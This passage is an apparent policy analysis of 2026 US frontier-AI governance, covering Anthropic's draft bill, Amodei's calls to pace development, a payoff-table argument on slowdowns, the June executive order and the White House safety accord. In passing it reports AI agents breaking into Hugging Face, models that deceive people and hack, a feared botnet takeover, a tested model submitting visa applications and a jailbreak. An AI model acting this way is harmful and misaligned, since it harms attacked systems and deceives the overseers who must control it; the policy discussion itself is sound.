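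Anthropic has an unusually good reason to fear that the government would abuse a power to block models. Rozen reports that earlier in 2026 the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and that the government responded by putting it on a national security blacklist. An official with an unchecked blocking power could punish such a company by falsely claiming that its next model poses a catastrophic risk. This is a strong argument for judicial review but a weak one for self-certified evaluators, who wouldn't protect a company from a vindictive official. The June framework contains a sensible compromise. In an emergency, the agency could impose a temporary block that would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. This would protect the public from a dangerous model without waiting for a trial, and a company whose model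 was wrongly blocked would lose a few weeks of sales.

### How much the draft shows about Anthropic

A bill is better evidence than an essay of what a company will accept, because it has to specify the thresholds, the burden of proof and the agency. This draft was also a lobbying document that Anthropic did not expect the public to read. Mowshowitz takes it as a sign that Anthropic would be roughly content with a compromise on these terms, without concluding that it shows the company's real position and that the framework was for show.

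The draft may also reflect what Anthropic thought Congress would pass. Cimino said that some members are reluctant to vote for any AI law that does not limit regulation at the state or federal level, and Republicans still controlled Congress at the time. A company might propose a weak law it does not prefer if it thinks no stronger one can pass. Still, an opening offer usually asks for more than the other side wants to give, and Anthropic's asked for less than a bipartisan bill that was already before the House.

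Anthropic's political spending suggests that it supports safety rules. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First, a group that backs congressional candidates who favor such rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). The political committee Leading the Future planned to spend $125 million on candidates who want lighter regulation. Anthropic's donation doesn't show how strict it thinks the rules should be, because a candidate who liked the leaked draft and one who wanted full licensing could both call themselves supporters of AI safety.

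By the end of November, Anthropic was asking for more. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the chief executive's sequel to a September essay, outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in the company, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the passage on state laws, which says that a federal bill should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. This position is a clear change from the October draft. The reason may have been the backlash, or the midterms, which gave Congress to a party more open to strict rules.

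Anthropic also began following a small part of the outline voluntarily. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research into making later models more capable. Lotz reports that Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). Amodei called this a very substantial delay in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Because these actions put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage, they are better evidence of its intentions than the essay is, but it can abandon them whenever it likes. In December, OpenAI also added to its proposals by calling for standards on human control of AI.

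### Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

The other large developers' decisions about voluntary safety practices and Europe's code give some idea of what they would accept. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it named Google DeepMind and Microsoft among the competitors that already had safety practices similar to its own. However, a company can follow a practice and still object to a law that requires it.

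Google, Microsoft and xAI signed the safety chapter of Europe's code and so accepted outside testing of most new models. This duty is stricter than the California rules that xAI challenged in court. Meta rejected the code but signed the White House pledge on independent audits, so it seems to object less to audits than to legal duties. OpenAI opposes a government gatekeeper in the United States but still operates in Europe, where the Commission can already order a model's withdrawal.

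## The September 2026 call by company heads to slow development

Anthropic's November outline grew out of an essay Amodei had published eleven weeks earlier, on September 12, in which he argued that the whole industry should slow the growth of AI capabilities. Within nine hours, the heads of three rival developers had publicly agreed, though on much less than the headlines suggested. The call soon faced the problem that no company wants to slow down alone.

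### How the call came about

The companies had been moving gradually toward the idea since June. That month, Anthropic said the world would benefit from having a way to slow or temporarily pause development, while OpenAI wanted governments to decide, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Employees asked for much the same thing in their July letter. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause", only a way to slow down later.

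By early September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted more than that. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes his statement that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the companies had shared safety standards.

On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in a post that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast quantities of data. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*. The post had over 115 million views by the next day. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before his equity would have vested, so he had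 no shares that would rise in value if he exaggerated how powerful Anthropic's models are. This is good evidence that he believed his accusation, but not that the accusation was correct.

Fortune (2026) counts at least five notable safety-motivated departures or mass statements at frontier companies since 2023. Coxon's drew more attention, perhaps partly because Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed him. The day before Amodei's essay came out, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also recently used a staff meeting to raise the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals.

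### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. The second is the Hugging Face break-in, which was carried out by a swarm of AI agents. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

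Amodei also says researchers would use the extra time to study dangerous behavior in AI models. He thinks the six-month pause proposed in a 2023 open letter made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about such behavior. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn more from them. He believes even one or two more years before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

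The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first. Amodei adds that pacing means taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm that this has happened, rather than halting training.

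### What the other company heads endorsed

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, gives the sequence of replies:

- **Elon Musk**, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. He named no measure.
- **Sam Altman** agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". He also promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access.
- **Demis Hassabis**, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, wrote that "the direction is correct" but that the details need working through. He named no measure either.

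All of this is stated support, the weakest level of acceptance. Altman's promise of embedded evaluators is the most concrete, but evaluators can only check whether a company has slowed down. Such checks are useful once a company has agreed to a limit, and nobody accepted one that Saturday.

Other company heads were less supportive. Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported independent evaluators but wanted to spread AI's benefits faster, and said that AI must not be controlled by "a handful of entities", according to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed with the call, according to *AI*, Parekh's 2026 newsletter post on Amodei's second essay.

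### Four things a company could slow

A slowdown could limit the computing power used for training, the growth of capabilities, the use of AI in AI research, or the release of finished models. Each limit needs a measurable quantity and someone to check it.

| What is limited | Quantity | Who could check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations in a training run | Inspectors with access to data centers | Better methods get more capability from the same computing power |
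| Capability growth | Scores on agreed tests | Evaluators who run the tests themselves | Developers can train for the tests |
| Automated AI research | Days before a new model may help to build the next one | Evaluators inside the company | Research is hard to separate from ordinary programming |
| Release | Launch date | Anyone | The company can go on using the model internally |

A delayed release is the easiest to verify but does the least to address Amodei's first worry, because recursive self-improvement takes place inside the company. In his November essay, he prefers a limit on automated research. Under this limit, developers could not use a new model with significantly greater capabilities to improve later frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend the wait. Someone must decide which models are "significantly" more capable, so this version also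 needs a measure of capability.

OpenAI has suggested perplexity as a measure of how well a model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens, so a lower score is better. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race and Proposes Industry Slowdown* (2026), Pachocki argues that companies can game ordinary benchmarks more easily than perplexity, and OpenAI has published its own scores over time.

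Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientific officer, replied that perplexity does not track a model's full range of abilities and that companies can game it too. Using it as a limit could also push companies toward post-training, the later stage when developers improve a model with feedback and practice tasks. Post-training can make a model much better at hacking without making it any better at predicting ordinary text. Anthropic would rather compare several measures. That seems sensible for judging danger, but it gives companies more to dispute when the measures are used to set a limit.

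A slowdown also needs a rule for companies that refuse to join. A law could bind every developer in the country, and the SAFE AI Act now before Congress includes powers to pace development. Without a law, companies that slowed down could reserve the right to speed up again if the others carried on.

### Why a company may not slow down alone

Suppose two companies, A and B, each have to choose between slowing down and racing. The payoffs below are invented, and higher is better.

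| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by racing whether B slows (4 against 3) or races (2 against 1). B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had slowed. If a regulator fined companies the equivalent of 2 points for racing, each would do better by slowing, whatever the other did.

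Fear of a catastrophe can make a company willing to slow down, but only if its rival does too. Suppose both companies lose 2 points whenever either one races, because a disaster would hurt them both. A now prefers to slow down if B does (3 against 2). But if B races, A gets −1 by slowing and 0 by racing, so it still races. A larger danger would not change this, because A suffers from B's racing either way. In this version, the companies need assurance that the others will also slow down, which evaluators and common measures are meant to provide.

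The second version is closer to what the company heads say. Pachocki believes that the companies want to slow down, but that any company that does so alone risks handing control of the technology to whoever doesn't.

Anthropic promised in its 2023 safety policy to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, whatever its competitors did. It dropped this unilateral promise in February 2026, and Kaplan told TIME that stopping would not have helped anyone while competitors pressed ahead. Seven months later, Amodei called for a joint slowdown. The two positions are consistent, since a company can refuse to slow alone and still want everyone to slow together. But the episode shows that a company may withdraw a voluntary promise just when keeping it would hurt its business.

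Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one company publicly stop its capability research, on its own terms, and move the staff to alignment and products. If no other company follows, it resumes the research, which limits what it loses by going first. Irving also doubts that companies would find it easier to promise to pause if others do, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals were doing.

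### The antitrust problem

A joint slowdown may also be illegal. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products, and good intentions are a poor defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

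Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He can be right about steps a company can take alone, such as letting in evaluators, publishing its scores or delaying its own model. An exemption matters more for agreements between competitors on who will train or release what, and when, which carry the greatest legal risk and would also slow the industry most. Congress could exempt such agreements, or it could write the limits into law so that the companies would only be obeying a rule.

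### The case against slowing down

President Trump rejected the idea the next day. He said that "very negative forces" were raising fears of things that "won't happen", and that he wanted to keep America's lead over China because "whoever wins AI wins". He conceded that "we could put guardrails". David Sacks, a former official in his administration, made a similar argument about China and dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, the call was a bid for "regulatory capture" or an election trick.

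Amodei partly accepts the point about China. He writes that democratic countries can slow down only by as much as their lead, because otherwise Chinese projects will overtake them. According to Parekh, Amodei puts that lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months in his later essay, but in the first essay he hopes for an extra year or two. On his own assumptions, American companies could not safely gain that much time by themselves. They would need China to slow down as well, or export controls on chips to widen the lead. Trump's objection is therefore strong against a long slowdown by America alone but weak against a delay of a few months.

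Others think the danger is exaggerated. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. He also argues that safety measures cost money, and that only a company with a lead can afford them. If the leaders paused, he says, the companies behind would catch up and everyone would take more risks. The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says this did not affect his views. His point about extinction does not answer Amodei, whose most immediate worry is a very destructive botnet.

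Critics quickly called the proposal self-interested. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was arguing for an end to open source and for concentrating power in Anthropic (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). When Anthropic floated a coordinated slowdown in June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa had told Scientific American that he didn't think the call was genuine (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*). Rules on pacing could protect the leading companies. The endorsers had other interests too, since Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centers and OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 plan. White adds that Anthropic had recently decided not to submit its Mythos 5.1 model to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing, which is hard to reconcile with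 a call for more outside scrutiny.

These motives are a good reason to distrust a promise nobody can check, but they have little bearing on whether slowing down is a good idea.

### Calls for a pause or a ban

Some critics consider pacing far too mild. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. This went further than the 2023 letter, which called for a six-month pause. Sanders and Casar's bill would turn a similar demand into law. But voters who would accept a pause often prefer a slowdown when that option is included in a poll.

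In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone, whoever builds it. A follow-up a year later (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien 2026) cites the summer's break-ins. If their argument is right, slowing down only postpones the disaster unless somebody uses the time to solve the problem or to stop. Amodei considers stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and he thinks safe AI is possible. He writes that Anthropic would stop if he no longer believed safe AI was possible. The main disagreement is therefore about how hard it is to make these systems safe, and the incidents so far cannot settle it.

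In November a related argument began over what a worried company should do if no general pause is available. One answer is to "stop unilaterally, raise awareness" (SURA), which the writer Scott Alexander opposes. In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he says his first choice is a pause that everyone accepts, including governments, and his second is a pause among the companies most concerned about safety. If both fail, he would rather have those companies stay ahead and use their lead to make their models safer.

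Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, answers that this last plan amounts to racing in practice, because every company believes it is the responsible one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, argues that the burden of proof falls on whoever keeps building something that might kill everyone.

They disagree about the payoff table's assumption that the danger is the same whether one company races or two. If one company's exit would slow the whole field or alarm governments into acting, stopping alone could be worthwhile. Coxon's resignation suggests that one person leaving can change the debate, and a leading company stopping would presumably change it more. But no company has tried stopping alone, and a rival could take the departing company's staff and customers.

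### What the companies changed afterwards

OpenAI says it has paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It has also proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Before passing each limit, developers would have to show that their safeguards work, starting with how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* had predicted that the company would soon find it hard to pace AI, and even harder to get every developer to agree on how.

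Anthropic delayed training its next model and adopted a 14-day wait before using new models in capability research. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better tools for detecting misuse, and it is moving over 100 technical staff to safety and security. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. These steps require sacrifices from Anthropic, so they partly answer Sacks's dare. But Amodei describes them as experiments, and since its stock market debut in November the company has had shareholders who may want faster releases.

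Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that a team from the nonprofit METR was getting employee-like access. METR's first assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), followed three weeks later and found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI. This supports Amodei's main reason for slowing down. However, the assessment also says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still share its general conclusions freely and disclose how far they depended on the redacted evidence.

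Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could speed up other developers. Those developers also need proof that Anthropic has slowed down, so they would have to take METR's word for it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks they shouldn't, because METR is too small, has close social ties to AI companies' staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The last objection is the most serious. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisors when it dislikes their findings, and only a law could give METR the same protection.

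The 14-day wait drew the sharpest criticism. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that six more generations of models would take Anthropic past the point where it could still stop its AI. Six 14-day waits would add only 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days, the length Amodei wants in law, would add 360 to 540 days, close to the year or two in his first essay. Both totals are probably too high, because researchers could keep working with older models during each wait. The longer delay would also use up the whole American lead over China, if that lead is no more than a year.

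## White House testing, restrictions and the September accord

Both the companies and the US government delayed models in 2026. President Trump opposes a law on frontier AI, yet within four months his administration set up a testing scheme, held up models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and got six companies to promise independent audits. This was a change from January 2025, when he revoked President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which had imposed testing and reporting requirements on AI developers, according to the law firm Linklaters.

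### The executive order of June 2

The administration changed course because new models had become so good at hacking. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) traces the government's first fears to Anthropic's Mythos, which the company had kept from the public.

Trump planned to sign an executive order on May 21 but postponed it, saying he did not like "certain aspects" of it. Mitchell (2026) writes in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that the delay reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. The earlier plan allowed 90 days for government review and the final one allows 30, according to the legal-article site Mondaq.

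On June 2 Trump signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also known as Executive Order 14409. Its testing scheme has three steps:

1. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability.
2. The developer of a covered model can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
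3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can prepare their defenses first.

Developers can decline to take part. The order also states that nothing in the section on testing authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

The 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, not its public release. If the government received a model on September 1, partners might get it on October 1 and the public some weeks later. The law firm Fenwick makes this point in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* and warns that the delay can therefore exceed 30 days in practice.

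The scheme is also narrower than the state laws, because the classified tests measure only hacking ability. A model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, but was mediocre at hacking, would not qualify. In keeping with this focus, the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency design the scheme, while the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, is only consulted. OpenAI's blueprint, published the same day, gave CAISI the central role.

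The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (DWT, 2026) calls the order a marked change from Trump's largely hands-off approach. That is fair, although a developer could still choose to ignore the order. Officials had 60 days to design the scheme. They had a draft ready for the companies to read in early August, and the scheme was in place by September.

### The June restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic launched Fable 5, a version of Mythos for general use, on June 9. Three days later the Commerce Department told the company to suspend foreign users' access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive also covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Anthropic could not easily sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models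 for everyone, including Americans.

SiliconANGLE reports that the government feared foreign adversaries would use Fable to attack American companies and infrastructure. Anthropic replied that the concern was a possible "narrow, non-universal jailbreak", meaning a trick that gets past a model's safeguards for some requests but not most. It added that the capability was widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

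Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had reason to play the problem down. But if its account is right, the government restricted one company for something its rivals' models could also do. The government had already put Anthropic on a national security blacklist, so it is hard to rule out that politics played a part.

The legal basis was export control. American export law generally treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, which probably explains why the directive applied to Anthropic's own staff. The main statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, gives the Commerce Department wide discretion and exempts its decisions from most of the ordinary rules for challenging an agency in court. Congress wrote the law to keep sensitive technology from other countries, not to decide whether a product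 is safe, so it would not easily cover a model that was dangerous mainly in the hands of Americans.

Ten days earlier, Trump's June order had disclaimed any licensing requirement. The two documents are consistent because the disclaimer applies only to the order's own testing scheme, and a later clause preserves any powers agencies have under other laws. The order therefore did not promise developers that the government would not interfere.

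In the same month, the administration asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), says the government wanted a temporary halt, while SiliconANGLE says it told OpenAI to "stagger" the release, which could mean that some customers got the model before others. Either way, the administration made a request rather than using export controls.

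Neither intervention kept models of this strength off the market for long. By November, Anthropic was selling Fable 5.2 and OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra, both newer than the models the government had delayed.

### How far releases depend on the government

The June actions created something closer to an informal blocking authority than the "de facto frontier AI licensing scheme" ARI describes. Under a licensing system, Fable 5 could not have gone on sale until an official approved it. Instead, Anthropic released it and the government stepped in afterwards. Real licensing would take a law, such as the MONITOR Act now before Congress.

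Mondaq suggests that the voluntary tests may be close to mandatory in practice, because a developer that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. The strength of this pressure depends on what the developer thinks it would avoid. If it expects a shutdown like Anthropic's to last 90 days and counts only lost sales, a 30-day review is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a shutdown by more than 33 percentage points, which is a lot to expect from a review. But the developer loses fewer sales to the review if it would have spent those weeks on its own tests anyway, and a company that wants government contracts has further reasons to cooperate.

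The government's influence is also limited to a few companies and mainly to one kind of danger. Developers still make most of the decisions themselves. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over its own safety concerns in late September, the day before the White House accord.

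So a frontier developer can legally release a model without approval, but it would be unwise to release one that is strong at hacking over the government's objection. The Trump administration does not want Congress to create a power to stop models, yet it has used one. OpenAI, which opposes such a power in its blueprint, has received an informal request of the same kind. Anthropic wants the government to have this power, but has been subject to it without the procedures and court review it was asking for.

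### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On September 29, after the company heads' call for pacing, over 30 people, most from the technology industry, met Trump at the White House. Six of them signed a document with him: Amodei for Anthropic, Huang for Nvidia, Musk for xAI, Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google, and company president Greg Brockman for OpenAI. The text is under 400 words long, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026).

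Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of it. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models is to have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep it from hacking other systems in unintended ways.
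2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning the four steps into law. It contains no penalties and originally had no deadlines.

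Duball relays a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about its models' security months before the Hugging Face break-in. The second and fourth layers would address that failure, because an internal team with real authority and a direct line to the board would have been harder to ignore.

The accord's audit is weaker than it sounds. The auditor checks whether the controls work as the company intended, so a company with lax controls could pass. The Illinois audit has a similar flaw, but it requires a qualified, independent auditor and a public summary, whereas the accord's auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board. The accord also does not name any result that would require a company to stop training or delay a release.

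Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign the accord, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft's decision is the more surprising, since it develops its own models and owns stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies signed Europe's code of practice, which is stricter and backed by law, so not signing the accord does not mean they reject outside testing.

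Reports cited by Stan say that Zuckerberg suggested the accord to Trump at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted it. Meta had refused to sign the European code, so the accord is a useful guide to what even a developer that dislikes binding rules will sign. Musk joked that the executives had essentially agreed to grade each other's homework. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do. Amodei also called it a start and said that how to deal with the risks was "still under discussion".

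Trump was more enthusiastic, calling the accord a "constitution". He seems to have seen it as a substitute for regulation rather than a first step toward it. Earlier that day he had promised never to "stifle" the technology and had rejected calls for guardrails.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump announced a task force to oversee his administration's work on AI. He called it the Super Intelligence Force because he had recently told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) lead it, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026).

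An incident at Anthropic prompted the task force's first action. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) cites a State Department spokesman as saying that a model the company was testing had submitted visa applications. The task force told developers to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). It formally adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*), and its 120 days run out in February 2027.

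The instruction on incidents covers some that California's law misses. A false visa application injures nobody, so a developer would probably not have to report it as a loss of control under SB 53. But developers can be fined for breaking California's narrow rule, while a task force cannot create a new legal duty with penalties, because only Congress can do that.

The FTC's involvement could matter because the agency can already act against companies that deceive consumers, which might include a company that publicly promises an audit and never commissions one. The case would be much easier to make for a promise with a date than for a promise of "robust" controls, because the meaning of "robust" is open to dispute.

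The companies gave the accord some dates on December 3, when they met the task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, and The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* both draw on the White House's statement:

| Deadline | What each of the six companies will do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
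| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These are improvements, because anyone will be able to see whether a company has announced a roadmap. But the audit has no deadline, so a company can hire an auditor in December and wait a long time for the findings. The auditors will also start a month before the minimum standards are due, so they can use that month to learn how the company works but can't yet check it against standards it hasn't finished. The board committee may also meet before there is much to review, and the companies promised only to "aim" for that meeting.

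It is also unclear how much the six sets of standards will have in common. They are internal, so each company could choose a different minimum unless the companies agree on a shared one at their regular meetings.

### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

AI companies have made promises like these before. In July 2023 the leaders of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI announced voluntary commitments at the White House, which President Biden called "real" and "concrete", as VOA reported. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies from several countries made a second set. Of the six companies in the 2026 accord, all but Nvidia were among them.

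| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main promises | Test models before release, protect unreleased models, share information about risks, label AI-generated content | Publish a safety framework that defines intolerable risks | Internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor, a board committee |
| If a model is too dangerous | No specific promise | Do not develop or release it | Fix the problem |
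| Deadline | None | Framework by February 2025 | None at first, then December 2026 and January 2027 |
| Penalty | None | None | None |

The 2023 commitments changed less than the ceremony suggested. The law firm Slaughter and May pointed out at the time that the companies already tested their models before release, and that the text did not specify who would do the testing or what it would involve. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Congress has passed no such regulations, so by their own terms the commitments still apply. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies had already adopted or promised some of the measures in the 2026 accord. The 2023 text, for example, included testing by outside experts.

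Formal compliance with the Seoul pledge has been better, with most of the leading developers publishing safety frameworks. In September 2025, 16 months after the summit, California made publishing them a legal requirement. The pledge probably made that law easier to pass.

The promise to hold back a dangerous model has held up less well. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause, which is hard to reconcile with the Seoul text, since that text made no exception for competition. ARI says that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises over the past two years, and that no outside rule prevented it. ARI campaigns for regulation, but Anthropic's change of policy supports its point. The dispute over whether OpenAI broke its framework with GPT-5.3-Codex also supports it, though less clearly.

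The companies have tended to keep promises that were easy to fulfill and check, such as publishing a document by a certain date. They have been less reliable when keeping a promise could put them behind their competitors. Based on that record, all six companies will probably hire auditors by December 31. It is much harder to predict whether they would delay an important model because an auditor found a serious problem, and the accord does not include a promise to do so.

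### Pledges or a law

The best argument for the accord is its speed. The companies signed it 17 days after Amodei's essay, and they are due to have external auditors by the end of 2026. Illinois is the only state with a law requiring such audits, and its requirement doesn't start until January 2028. No comparable federal law could have taken effect as quickly as the accord, even without Trump's opposition.

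Companies can also revise a pledge more easily than Congress can revise a law. The signatories added deadlines to the accord in about two months. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters in September that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the principles and legislative solutions in an earlier report by a House task force on AI, Duball writes. If Congress had turned that report into detailed rules, developers might now be following outdated ones. This argument is weaker against a law that lets a regulator update the details, as New York's does.

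Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees the accord as a path toward a self-regulation standard. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) calls it in many ways a positive step but says other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, which companies also need to make their models safer.

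Eric Barbry, a French lawyer, raised the main objection when he asked, speaking to AFP, who would punish a company that breaks the principles. He added that the audit, the most powerful tool in the accord, would not stop incidents like the break-ins. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wants legal liability, regulation and a change in the race that pushes developers toward unsafe decisions. Eight days before the accord, over 20 countries, including Germany and Canada but not the United States, called for mandatory testing and independent reviews of the most advanced models.

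Pascal's point about the race is the strongest of these. A company that cuts corners to launch first gains as much under the accord as it did before, because the accord sets no penalty for doing so. Auditors can help companies trust each other only if competitors learn what the auditors find, but under the accord the findings go to each company's own board.

Barbry also told AFP that companies cannot simply ignore voluntary codes. One reason is that people can sue. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, and American courts often consider an industry's own standards when they decide whether a company was careless. A developer that signed the accord but never built the controls would have to explain why. This gives the pledge a little legal force after an accident, but that would be of little help if the accident were a catastrophe.

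The companies have their own reason to prefer a law. The current arrangement is usually lenient toward them, but it gives them little protection when the government restricts a model. ARI wants a "fair and clearly defined procedure" for such restrictions, with consequences that do not depend on "political whims". Anthropic had no such procedure when it lost its newest models overnight in June. A statute could specify what evidence the government needs, how long a restriction lasts and who hears an appeal.

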